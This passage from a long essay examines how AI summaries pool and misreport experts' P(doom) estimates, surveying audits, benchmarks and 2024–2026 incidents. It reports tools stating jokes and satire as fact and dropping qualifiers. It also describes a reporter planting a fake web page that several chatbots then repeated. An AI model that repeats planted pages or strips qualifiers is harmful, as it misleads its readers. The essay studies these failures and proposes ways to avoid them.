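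Weighting also treats a joker as someone without an opinion. The listener in that example thought the researcher might believe 1, 10, 50 or 99%, with a probability-weighted average of 47%. Using 47% as the tenth estimate gives a mean of 9.2%. That's higher than 7.7% because the listener assumes that people who joke that we're all doomed are more worried than their colleagues. And if one estimate is zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever positive weight that estimate gets, since zero odds raised to any positive power are still zero.

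Both 7.7% and 9.2% are also compromises that are wrong whether or not the tenth expert was joking. If the expert was joking, the nine others say 5%, and if the expert was serious, the mean is 14.4%. When only one remark is in doubt, a summary can easily give both 5% and 14.4%.

Trimmed means and medians can hide sincere extreme answers as well as jokes. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, and the other ten sincerely put it at 99%. The median is 5%, and so is a trimmed mean that drops ten answers from each end. Both would also be 5% without those ten experts. A reader would surely want to know that one expert in ten considers catastrophe nearly certain.

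Trimming also affects the two sides unequally. Among the nine varied estimates above, dropping the lowest (1%) and the highest (50%) lowers the mean from 14% to 10.7%, because the high one was much farther from the rest. When most estimates are small, cutting equal numbers from both ends makes the group look calmer. A tool can justify trimming by a remark's context, but dropping an estimate only because it's extreme amounts to a false dismissal, even when a formula does it.

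### Pooling the whole table

A tool that ignored the footnotes could pool the Wikipedia table by taking the midpoint of each range, except Yampolskiy's, where it would use the low end. It would read "over 80%" as 80% and use Hinton's adjusted figure. It would skip Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, whose entries say only "above 0%", leaving 37 numbers to pool.

| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
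| Mean | 36% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping four from each end | 33% |
| Median | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% |
| The same, without the two zeros (Andreessen and Booch) | 31% |
| The same, with Yampolskiy at 99.999999% | 39% |

Any of these could appear in an answer as "the average expert estimate". The difference between 31% and 39% comes from how many nines one man typed in a post on X. Karnofsky's entry is 50%, but he didn't give that figure as his own in the remark it is based on.

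No pooling rule can make the result represent experts in general. Wikipedia lists people who became known for their estimates, along with two technology journalists and a live streamer, and the list's median of 20% is four times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. Other collections are narrower. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99%*, a post promoting a search tool for AI safety interviews, takes its range from a handful of well-known people and, as a commenter pointed out, excludes many others. It says LeCun "thinks the whole framing is wrong" but gives no number for him, so his view doesn't affect the range.

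### Is a P(doom) worth reporting?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a model, as astronomers do with asteroid sizes and impacts, but nobody has such a model for AI. The third is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

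A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because mistakes about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling them apart, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. They also see no reason to expect pooling forecasts to help, since errors cancel only when they differ, and people who work on AI or enjoy forecasting may share the same bias.

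Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that the numbers convey little is a remark by Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. In their account, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

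This argument is persuasive about the numbers but less so about what to do without them. A reader of the essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They also say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, but that looks weaker now that those forecasters have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Their argument is about policy, though. A summary that says "Khan puts the risk at 15% and calls that optimistic" is accurate and rather informative, whatever the true risk is.

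Other critics, including Isaac King in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, treat a high estimate as a social signal. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the same of parts of the AI safety community. If they are right, some estimates are performative, and pooling them measures how people want to appear. But a person can signal membership in a group with a number they also believe.

A speaker's estimate also depends on what they assume people will do. Some give a low figure because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down, others because they think there is no danger and no need to slow down. A table of the figures would show the two groups as agreeing, though they would support opposite policies.

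Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his show *Doom Debates* for their P(doom), defends the question but concedes that an answer may give only about one bit of useful information, which is whether the guest is somewhere between 10 and 90% or very confident one way or the other. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. By Shapira's count, more than a third of his guests fall outside the 10–90% range. If exactly a third did, learning whether a guest is inside the range would give 0.92 bits, so his estimate is about right.

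He thinks this one bit matters because people's policies tend to follow from it. He describes a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball that became much clearer once Tegmark said over 90% and Ball said under 0.1%.

Sorting by Shapira's bands also avoids most of the damage described above. Of the 37 numbers from the Wikipedia table, nine are below 10%, 24 are between 10 and 90%, and four are above 90%. It makes no difference how many nines Yampolskiy typed, whether LeCun's asteroid comparison means 0.01% or one in a million, or whether Booch's oxygen comparison counts as zero. Karnofsky's remark also fits this scheme, because he was saying that the middle band is the reasonable one. But a plain quip of 99% still lands in the top band. The bands also put 0.01% and 5% in the same group, though for a population of eight billion those probabilities mean 800,000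 and 400 million expected deaths.

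## How often AI summaries take jokes and exaggeration literally

A single joke can distort a pooled estimate if an AI tool mistakes it for a forecast. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens. The frequency depends on how often non-literal remarks get into the material a tool summarizes and how often the tool then reports them as sincere. Researchers have measured things that resemble one or the other of these rates, mostly in answers about the news, and reporters have documented some spectacular individual mistakes. This evidence is enough for a rough estimate with wide margins.

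### Journalists' ratings of 2,709 answers

The closest thing to a field test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were ones audiences had asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and each came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

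They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). In 6% of the answers, or about 160, the assistant had significant trouble separating opinion from fact. For example, Copilot told the Czech broadcaster as fact that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", when its source was an interview in which the politician Alexandr Vondra was praising NATO membership.

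A few of the mistakes involved comedy. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini based part of its answer on *Charline Explodes the Facts*, a comedian's satirical radio segment. It repeated her double entendre about Musk's right arm in an otherwise serious reply, reworded one of her lines, and didn't mention that she was joking. It linked instead to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this material. When asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity repeated a satirical column's idea that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility, without indicating that the column was satire.

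The 6% isn't a rate for jokes, because most of the EBU's examples under that heading are sincere opinions that the assistant stated as fact or credited to the wrong person. Copilot, for instance, attributed a finding about forest fires to the German broadcaster ZDF when it came from Clair Barnes, a climate researcher whom ZDF had reported on. The 6% is also a share of all answers, most of which probably drew on no jokes. If 30 of the 2,709 answers had drawn on a joke and 10 of those had reported it as fact, the error rate would be 0.4% of all answers but a third of the answers that drew on a joke. Nobody counted the jokes in the sources, so the study can't provide the rate for jokes alone.

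The share of answers that confused opinion with fact ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so chance would produce a standard deviation of about two percentage points around the 6% average. The highest figure is five standard deviations above the average, much too far for chance to explain. The raters may have applied different standards, or the assistants may have done worse in some languages.

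The study allows rough lower and upper limits on how often AI answers to news questions used satire as a factual source in mid-2025. It describes at least three such answers, one from Gemini and two from Perplexity, out of about 3,100 to common and local questions. That is 0.1%, and the true share is probably higher because the study gave these as examples and did not count every case. The study classed Gemini's use of the radio segment as a failure to separate opinion from fact, so the 6% is a rough upper limit on serious cases.

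AI answers about expert opinion are likely to be less reliable than answers to the average news question. The journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 40% of the answers about Orbán and 38% of those on whether climate change was getting better, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. They also found that 12% of answers with direct quotations had significant problems with the accuracy of the quotations. This matters for jokes because a small change of wording can remove the clue that someone was joking, as when a quotation of Altman's line about the end of the world drops the "sort of".

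Some of the other mistakes would also distort a summary of what experts think:

- Copilot used a Czech article about a debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them.
- Gemini relied heavily on Nvidia's own pages and repeated marketing language about its graphics cards, the sort of puffery that American courts assume nobody believes.
- Perplexity found nothing about Musk's salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. A tool that reasoned this way about experts would treat someone's silence on AI risk as a forecast of no risk.

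The share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's own set fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the international study. The EBU (2025) was then looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. In July 2026 it was still relying on the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The models behind all four assistants have changed a great deal since those figures came out.

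### Why accuracy checks can miss a misread joke

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger audit, is more reassuring about accuracy in general. It covers 41,331 summaries of articles from 15 American news outlets, written by the AI features built into Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. A language model compared each sentence of a summary with the article. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5% and did neither for 14.7%. The researchers also read 90 summaries closely and found that most errors came from loose wording or added background, and few from invention.

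But a summary can pass this kind of check and still misreport a joke. Suppose an article quotes a researcher as saying, "Oh, we're all toast," and mentions that the audience laughed. The summary reads, "The researcher said that humanity is doomed." A checker will find a very similar claim in the article and may well mark the sentence as supported. *FACTWASH* (2026), a paper on the notes that AI agents keep, describes the same weakness with hearsay. If a summary keeps a claim but omits that it was a rumour, a standard factuality score counts the summary as correct.

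The browsers also toned down the anger in 56.1% of angry articles and the fear in 21.2% of fearful ones. Xia and colleagues found that they made the writing less personal, too. This may be welcome in political news, but it is bad for hyperbole, because readers often rely on a heated or personal tone to recognize that a claim isn't literal. "I swear this technology is going to kill every last one of us" sounds like venting, but a summarizer that keeps the claim and drops the emotion will produce something like "The speaker expects AI to cause human extinction", which sounds like a considered view.

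Changes in tone can also misrepresent sincere speakers. A frightened expert may come across as mildly concerned, which is a weaker form of false dismissal. The opposite also happened, with 11.7% of the articles that expressed no fear getting a summary that did. Xia and colleagues didn't study jokes, so their results show only that the summaries lose some of the evidence a reader would need to spot one.

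Another possible stand-in is how often assistants cite unreliable sources. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. They rated the cited websites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets and puts satirical ones in a separate category. The share of rated sources that were non-credible ranged from 0.7% for Perplexity to 2.3% for GPT-4o.

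Misread jokes could be more common than these low figures suggest, because the ratings apply to outlets, not individual sentences. Radio France is a respectable broadcaster that also employs comedians, and an ordinary business news site reported Altman's quip. A tool that excluded every satirical website would avoid some bad answers, such as those about eating rocks, but would still take an AI executive's stage joke literally.

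### What gets lost when answers are short

Asking for brevity seems to make models worse at handling false premises, some of which come from satire. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) wrote questions in English, French and Spanish, some based on reliable sources such as Wikipedia and *Le Monde*, and others on satirical sites, including The Onion and its French and Spanish counterparts, or on forums with ironic or misleading posts. One question was which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the far-right Rassemblement National won the elections. The paper's example of a bad answer is that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a secret agreement between the two governments.

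The researchers asked 17 models the questions, with either neutral instructions or instructions to keep answers short. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote, with a note explaining the joke when a question was based on satire. Instructions to be brief reduced the models' resistance to misinformation by up to 20%, and the drop was statistically significant in 11 of the 17. This is probably because correcting a false premise takes more words than going along with it.

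The 20% is the largest drop, not the typical one. It combines questions based on facts with questions based on satire and other misinformation, so the effect on satire alone could be larger or smaller. *Phare* also didn't test summarizing. The models answered from what they had learned in training, without seeing the article. The models it tested date from May 2025 or earlier, so the effect may differ in size in current ones.

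The ratings by broadcasters fit the same pattern. Copilot had significant problems with missing context in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for each of the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed the difference to Copilot's answers being the shortest.

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment on the short notes that AI agents often keep about past conversations. It tested whether a warning that a claim is unconfirmed survives when a model compresses such notes. The model had to shorten 60 claims, each with its warning in brackets, along with unrelated notes. In one condition, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words. It dropped the claim entirely in 52% of trials, kept it with its warning in 21%, and stored it as plain fact in 28%. Of the claims that survived, 28 / (21 + 28) = 57% had lost the warning.

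Over the two tightest word limits, the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the warning 41% of the time, compared with 14% for Haiku. Padding the warning didn't help, but putting it in a separate labelled field did, and Haiku then stored only 20% of the surviving claims as plain fact. In the earlier *FACTWASH* work, Kwon found that 55% of the notes an AI made from conversational hearsay lost the claim's uncertain status, compared with 7% of notes made from business email. Podcasts and stage interviews are much closer to conversation than to business email.

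A reporter's "he joked" is a qualifier like "unconfirmed", and a model that has to save words may drop it too, though these experiments didn't include jokes. The loss would compound if summaries were made from other summaries. If each summary kept "he joked" 80% of the time, the phrase would remain after three rounds only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Summaries can also exaggerate what an expert said. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Some summaries went beyond the findings, for instance by turning "the treatment was effective in these patients" into "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of such a broad claim were almost five times as high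 in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the likelihood of overgeneralizing compared with a simple request for a summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, at least among those available in early 2025.

This doesn't conflict with the finding that browser summaries soften the news, because a sentence like "The treatment is effective" can be calmer than most headlines and still claim too much. Medical papers contain few jokes, so the 26 to 73% range can't be used to estimate how often AI summaries take jokes and exaggeration literally. It does show that an extreme statement in an AI summary isn't good evidence that the expert made one. A summary that says "AI researchers expect human extinction" might be based on a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or something comparable.

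### Four mistakes from 2024

The best-known cases all come from one year, and each tool lost something different.

| Tool and date | What people had written | What the tool reported | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, April 2024 | Jokes about the sun disappearing during a solar eclipse | The sun's odd behaviour had baffled experts | Tone |
| Grok, April 2024 | Remarks that a basketball player was throwing "bricks" | He faced accusations of vandalizing houses with bricks | Idiom |
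| Google AI Overviews, May 2024 | A satirical article from The Onion | Geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day | Source |
| Apple Intelligence, late 2024 | "That hike almost killed me" | An attempted suicide | Idiom and tone |

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was writing headlines for trending topics on X. On the day of the eclipse, many users pretended not to know where the sun had gone. Their jokes depended on everyone knowing about the eclipse, so hardly anyone needed to mention it. Grok treated the posts as reports of public confusion and added experts who were not in them. Although it involved no expert opinion, this is the closest of the four cases to misreported expert opinion.

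It also shows a danger in counting posts. A claim that thousands of people repeat independently is probably worth reporting, but a good joke spreads in much the same way, with each person adding a variation. A tool that treats repetition as confirmation is more likely to report a joke as fact the more popular the joke is.

The basketball player was Klay Thompson, who had missed all ten of his shots in the game that ended his team's season. A "brick" is a badly missed shot. Language models could explain this slang in 2024, and Grok would probably have done so correctly if asked. As with the price of kettles, having the knowledge didn't guarantee that the model would use it to interpret a remark.

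The rock advice came from a 2021 article in The Onion that cited geologists at the University of California, Berkeley. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in a blog post at the end of May 2024 that hardly anyone had seriously asked how many rocks to eat, so the web had very little on the question. Serious sources rarely bother to deny absurd claims, and a joke is sometimes the only page that answers such a question directly. Google's tool used a copy of the article that a geological software company had reposted on its own site, so checking the web address against a list of satirical sites would not have caught it.

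An assistant could say it found no serious source, but assistants seldom decline to answer. In the EBU study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

Apple's mistake came from a feature that condenses notifications into a line or so, using a model small enough to run on a phone. The message was ordinary hyperbole, and its sender was obviously alive. In the summary, the person then recovered and went hiking. A human reader would have noticed that this made no sense as an account of a suicide attempt and looked for another meaning, as Grice says hearers do when a remark is plainly false.

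These cases can't show how common such errors are. People share screenshots of AI mistakes because they're funny, and Reid said some that circulated in May 2024 were fake. She reported policy violations on fewer than one in every seven million different queries that produced an AI answer, but that rate counted harmful or obscene content, not misread jokes.

The more serious problem is that only absurd errors become famous. If an AI researcher jokes that the risk of catastrophe is 60% and a summary reports the figure as sincere, nobody takes a screenshot, because plenty of researchers sincerely give such estimates. The entry that listed Altman's quip as a P(doom) of more than 50% looked no stranger than the sincere estimates around it. False dismissals are even harder to notice, because when a tool mistakes a sincere warning for banter and leaves it out, the summary shows no sign of the omission.

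### Cases from 2026

The problem persisted in February 2026, when a BBC technology reporter tested several chatbots. His column, also published in the Namibian Sun as *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, describes an article he posted on his own website. The article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked him first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini app were repeating the ranking to people who asked about the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism. ChatGPT also repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

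As with the rocks, this worked because only one page answered the question. The chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke, which suggests that they could recognize absurdity but didn't always act on it. This was one reporter's informal test, using a claim he invented to fool the chatbots, so it doesn't give an error rate or show how they would have treated a real expert's quip in a long interview.

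According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake papers about it in early 2024. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The papers thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated outright that it was made up. Copilot and Gemini still described bixonimania as a real condition, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. The case made the news in 2026, but the quoted answers date from April 2024, so they are evidence about the models of that time.

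Unlike Grok's eclipse jokes, the bixonimania papers contained plenty of signs that they were not serious, but these were in places such as the acknowledgments and the funding statement, which someone extracting the medical content would skip. Some human scientists also cited the papers, apparently without reading them. A podcast summary can fail in a similar way if the tool extracts a forecast but leaves out the host's "be serious" two lines later.

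Current flagship models understand jokes much better than those of 2024, and the best now recognize most irony in tests. Their remaining mistakes are more likely to come from constraints, such as seeing a single sentence without the surrounding conversation or having to answer in 20 words, than from misunderstanding humour. Cheap tools that run on small models face these constraints too, but still have trouble understanding jokes. Gupta and colleagues found that such a model can explain satire well while accepting its premise as fact.

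### A rough estimate for expert opinion

Suppose someone asks a tool what experts think about the risks of AI, and it draws on ten remarks. If *j* is the share of such remarks that are jokes and *m* is the share of jokes that the tool reports as sincere, the chance that at least one joke ends up in the answer as a forecast is

1 − (1 − j × m)¹⁰.

This assumes that the remarks are independent. Nobody has measured *j* or *m* for experts, but other results can suggest plausible values.

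A low value for *m* is 10.5%, because GPT-4 Turbo missed 4 of 38 sarcastic texts when researchers asked it directly whether each text was sarcastic. A tool that is summarizing isn't asked that question. A high value is 57%, the rate at which Haiku 4.5 lost warnings under extreme compression, although that figure concerns hearsay rather than jokes, and a good model with enough room should do much better.

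The earlier example of 1,000 expert remarks assumed that 3% were jokes (*j*). The share could be higher among the remarks a tool selects, because search engines may favour jokes. *Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024) added about a million sarcastic passages to a collection of texts. These made up 4.5% of the collection but 9.7 to 16.2% of the top search results, depending on the search system, which is 2.2 to 3.6 times their share of the collection. Many were sarcastic versions of existing passages, so real jokes may behave differently. But reporters also like a memorable line, and people are still quoting Altman's quip eleven years later. If selection triples the share of jokes, *j* becomes 9%.

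| Share of remarks that are jokes | Tool misreads 10.5% of jokes | Tool misreads 57% of jokes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 6% |
| 3% | 3% | 16% |
| 9% | 9% | 41% |

Each entry in the table is the percentage of answers that would report at least one joke as a forecast. For a good current tool, the left-hand column seems most likely, which means 1 to 9% of answers to this kind of question. That range could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It is consistent with the limits of about 0.1% and 6% for news questions in 2025, given that many of those questions had plain factual answers.

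Errors will probably be more common in tools that run on small models or compress ten opinions into one sentence. The source material may matter even more. Experts have little reason to joke in a survey that asks for a probability but joke fairly often on podcasts and social media, so a tool that relies on those belongs nearer the bottom of the table.

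## How an AI summary should report doubtful statements, and how to test it

Even a good tool sometimes cannot tell whether an expert was joking, but it still has to write something. Evidence supports several of the six steps proposed below, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

### Six steps from remark to sentence

1. *Keep the exact words, along with the date, the venue and the question the speaker was answering.* A tool can correct a wrong interpretation later only if it still has the original. The EBU published the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the mistakes assistants make, together with its study of AI answers about the news. In one example, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". He had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Dates matter as well. Copilot told a BBC journalist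 that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, on the strength of a page from 2006.

2. *Look for a fuller statement by the same speaker.* This might be an essay, a paper or a long interview, ideally from before the remark attracted attention. Altman's blog post is the best evidence that he was worried when he made his quip about great companies. The tool should also find out who the speaker is. In another of the toolkit's examples, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on President Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. If the search finds nothing, the tool should record that and draw no conclusion from it.

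3. *Write down the likely readings, with a probability for each.* Otherwise the tool will settle on one reading, and nobody will know that there were others. The nonprofit behind AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) gave Apple's summarizer 70,000 workplace scenarios containing an ambiguous pronoun. In 77% of cases the summary attached the pronoun to a particular profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. AppleInsider objects that the scenarios were artificial and that real messages may not be so ambiguous. That matters less here, because experts' doubtful remarks are ambiguous by definition. The readings belong in a separate field, since Kwon found that a warning survived compression better there than inside the text.

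4. *Give a number only if the speaker gave one, and attach its event, period and conditions.* The toolkit shows what happens to a number without its conditions. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analyzed in 2024, which is 11%. But only 29 of those events had enough data for a verdict, so the meaningful share was 25 of 29, or 86%. A number that was probably a joke can appear inside the quotation but not in a table or an average.

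5. *Keep remarks apart from survey results.* The people whom reporters quote aren't a representative sample, and an anonymous survey can't show what any one of them thinks.

6. *Tell the reader when the reading is uncertain, and why.* The toolkit's checklist for a good answer includes conveying the right level of uncertainty. In its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks them to do this in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless someone requests them. Readers of climate reports did understand such phrases better with numbers alongside. Still, a sentence like "There is an 85% chance that she was joking about the 99%" would confuse most people. The reason for the doubt is more useful than either, because a reader who learns that the audience laughed can disagree with the tool.

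The probabilities in step 3 also let people test the tool. If it gives each of 100 readings an 80% chance, and the speakers later confirm what they meant, about 80 of those readings should be right.

### Six remarks and two summaries

Suppose someone asks a tool what experts think about the danger from AI, and it finds these six items, all of them invented.

| Speaker and setting | Words | What else the tool found |
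| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher, written interview, March 2026 | "About 5% for human extinction from AI by 2100" | A paper with the same figure and the reasoning behind it |
| Economist, podcast, June 2026 | "If we build superintelligence, 10 to 20% that we lose control for good" | Nothing |
| Startup founder, conference stage, May 2026 | "Ninety-nine percent, so drink the good wine now" | Laughter on the recording, and an essay of hers from 2024 that calls the danger serious but gives no number |
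| Robotics professor, social media, July 2026 | "The risk is zero. My dishwasher is likelier to become pope" | A long article arguing that current methods won't produce dangerous machines |
| Satirical website, August 2026 | "Poll: Nine in Ten AI Experts Expect to Lose Jobs Before AI Kills Everyone" | A page on which the site describes itself as satire |
| Campaign group, banner, September 2026 | "Shut the labs or we all die" | A policy paper that calls the risk unacceptable but gives no number |

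A tool that skips the procedure might produce this:

> Experts disagree widely about whether AI will wipe out humanity. Five recent estimates range from 0 to 100% and average 44%. In one poll, nine in ten AI experts said they expected AI to kill everyone.

The 44% is the mean of 5, 15, 99, 0 and 100, where the 100 is the slogan counted as certainty. The quip and the slogan make up more than 90% of the sum. Averaging only the two real estimates would give 10%, which is no better, because one is about extinction and the other is about losing control of a machine that may never exist. The summary might still pass a sentence-by-sentence accuracy check.

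For the founder, a careful tool might record an 85% chance that she was joking about the figure but is worried, 10% that she meant the figure, and 5% that she isn't worried at all. For the professor, it might put 70% on "zero" meaning "very unlikely" and 30% on his meaning no risk whatsoever. It could then write:

> Two of these people estimated the chances of different events. In an interview in March 2026, a safety researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 5%. On a podcast in June, an economist gave 10 to 20% for a permanent loss of human control, assuming someone builds superintelligence. Others expressed strong views without giving a usable number. A startup founder told a conference, "Ninety-nine percent, so drink the good wine now." The audience laughed, and she has written elsewhere that she considers the danger serious, so she was probably joking about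 the figure but not the worry. A robotics professor posted that the risk "is zero" and that his dishwasher was likelier to become pope. He has argued at length that current methods won't produce dangerous machines, but it's unclear whether he means zero literally. A campaign group that wants the AI labs closed uses the slogan "Shut the labs or we all die." These remarks don't show how common each view is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

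The summary omits the satirical poll because it doesn't come from an expert. If the site's writer were an AI researcher, the article might be worth mentioning as satire.

The good summary is about five times as long as the bad one, and many products don't have the room. Since short summaries tend to lose qualifiers, a tool that has to cut should drop whole remarks and keep the remaining ones intact. This version has 35 words, four fewer than the bad summary:

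> Two of the five speakers gave estimates: about 5% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 10 to 20% for a permanent loss of control if someone builds superintelligence. The others gave no usable figure.

It loses the founder's worry and the professor's scorn, but nothing in it is false.

### Quote, interpret or leave out

A good summary interprets some remarks for the reader. A developer could instead have the tool quote everything without comment or ignore informal remarks, and sensible people defend both policies.

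A tool that quotes a remark without comment avoids misjudging the speaker's intention and lets readers decide for themselves. This also suits a company that doesn't want to be accused of putting words into an executive's mouth. But written words are poor evidence of tone, as Kruger and colleagues' email experiment showed. The tool also still interprets the remark when it chooses where to end the quotation, as the shortened versions of Altman's quip illustrate.

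An accurate quotation can still be unethical if it misleads. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, asks Claude never to create a false impression, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. A tool would create a false impression if it had good reason to think the founder was joking but reported only that she "said ninety-nine percent".

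Interpreting and labeling a doubtful statement lets readers benefit from a search that most of them will never do. But a label can be wrong about someone who was sincere. If a tool had tagged Hubinger's post about AI killing all humans as "hyperbole", it would have told readers that he didn't believe something he had just said he earnestly believed. People would reasonably take that as an insult. Automatic detectors would make this mistake often, because when jokes are rare, most of the remarks they flag are sincere.

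Labels do less harm if they describe the circumstances, as in "to laughter" or "in a post on 1 April", instead of what the speaker was thinking. Even accurate circumstances can suggest a motive, though. Hubinger did write his post "weeks before his company sold shares to the public", but many readers will take that phrase to mean that he was promoting the sale. A tool that mentions a possible motive should also mention evidence against it, such as how long the speaker has held the view.

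Leaving out informal remarks is the simplest policy and probably the best for some questions. Someone who wants to know what AI researchers in general think will learn more from a survey with defined events than from a dozen podcast clips. But the policy hides what influential people say. An executive's quip about the end of the world may be poor evidence about the risk, but the public may still need to know about it because he helps decide how companies build AI. The policy would also exclude Hubinger's post, which was a sincere and fairly complete forecast.

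Published guidance gives reasons both to omit doubtful remarks and to report them. OpenAI's guidance ranks giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one, which seems to favor omitting them. But a summary that omits a remark still looks complete to the user. The same guidance treats leaving out certain viewpoints as a way of steering the user, and the toolkit counts omitting an important viewpoint as a failure even when the rest of the answer is right.

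The choice of policy should depend mainly on the question. For "What do experts think?", a tool should lead with surveys and use remarks as illustrations. For "What does Sam Altman think?", it has to use remarks, and it should interpret them wherever it has evidence beyond the wording. If it searches and finds no such evidence, it should quote the remark without interpretation and say that the tone is unclear. Nobody seems to have compared what readers believe under the three policies, so this ranking rests on argument.

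### What companies and publishers have done

Apple has tried both labeling and leaving things out. The BBC complained that Apple's notification summaries were garbling its headlines, and that one summary falsely reported that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Apple then promised to make it clearer which text its software had written. The technology writer Jason Snell replied in *Apple Intelligence summaries might get warning labels. That’s not enough* that a label would leave the wrong text in place. He suggested letting publishers opt out, and summarizing the full article instead of a headline that an editor had already compressed.

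Apple then went further than it had promised. Gizmodo's *Apple’s Notifications Summaries Were So Bad It’s Just Turning Them Off* (2025) reports that a test version of the iPhone software stopped summarizing notifications from news and entertainment apps and put all other summaries in italics. Android Authority reports that both changes reached the public in iOS 18.3. In July 2025 the paused summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26, where AppleInsider noted that the option to switch them on for news carried a red warning that "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* describes their return for everyone in the finished iOS 26.

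None of these changes shows readers which sentence to doubt. The summary of the message about the hike that "almost killed" its sender would have appeared in italics, but it would still have reported an attempted suicide. Apple also does not appear to have published error rates from before and after any of the changes.

Google mostly chose to leave doubtful material out of its AI answers. Its May 2024 post about the advice to eat rocks, *AI Overviews*, announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and humor and restrictions on forum posts and other user-generated content that could give misleading advice. One such post had apparently suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google gave no figure for how many satire errors remained. The filters can't have caught everything, because AI Overviews were still repeating a reporter's invented hot-dog championship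 in February 2026, although that article was on a personal website and didn't look like ordinary satire.

The companies' written rules are mostly about what their own models assert. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless it is quoting or citing someone, and should give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong its evidence is. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from *performative* ones, which both sides know don't express the speaker's own view, such as a persuasive essay that a user has requested. This sense is narrower than that of a performative claim by an expert, whose audience may not know that the expert doesn't mean it. Anthropic states that these honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions, but a summary that reports a joke as a belief would still break the rule against false impressions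 if Claude knew it was a joke.

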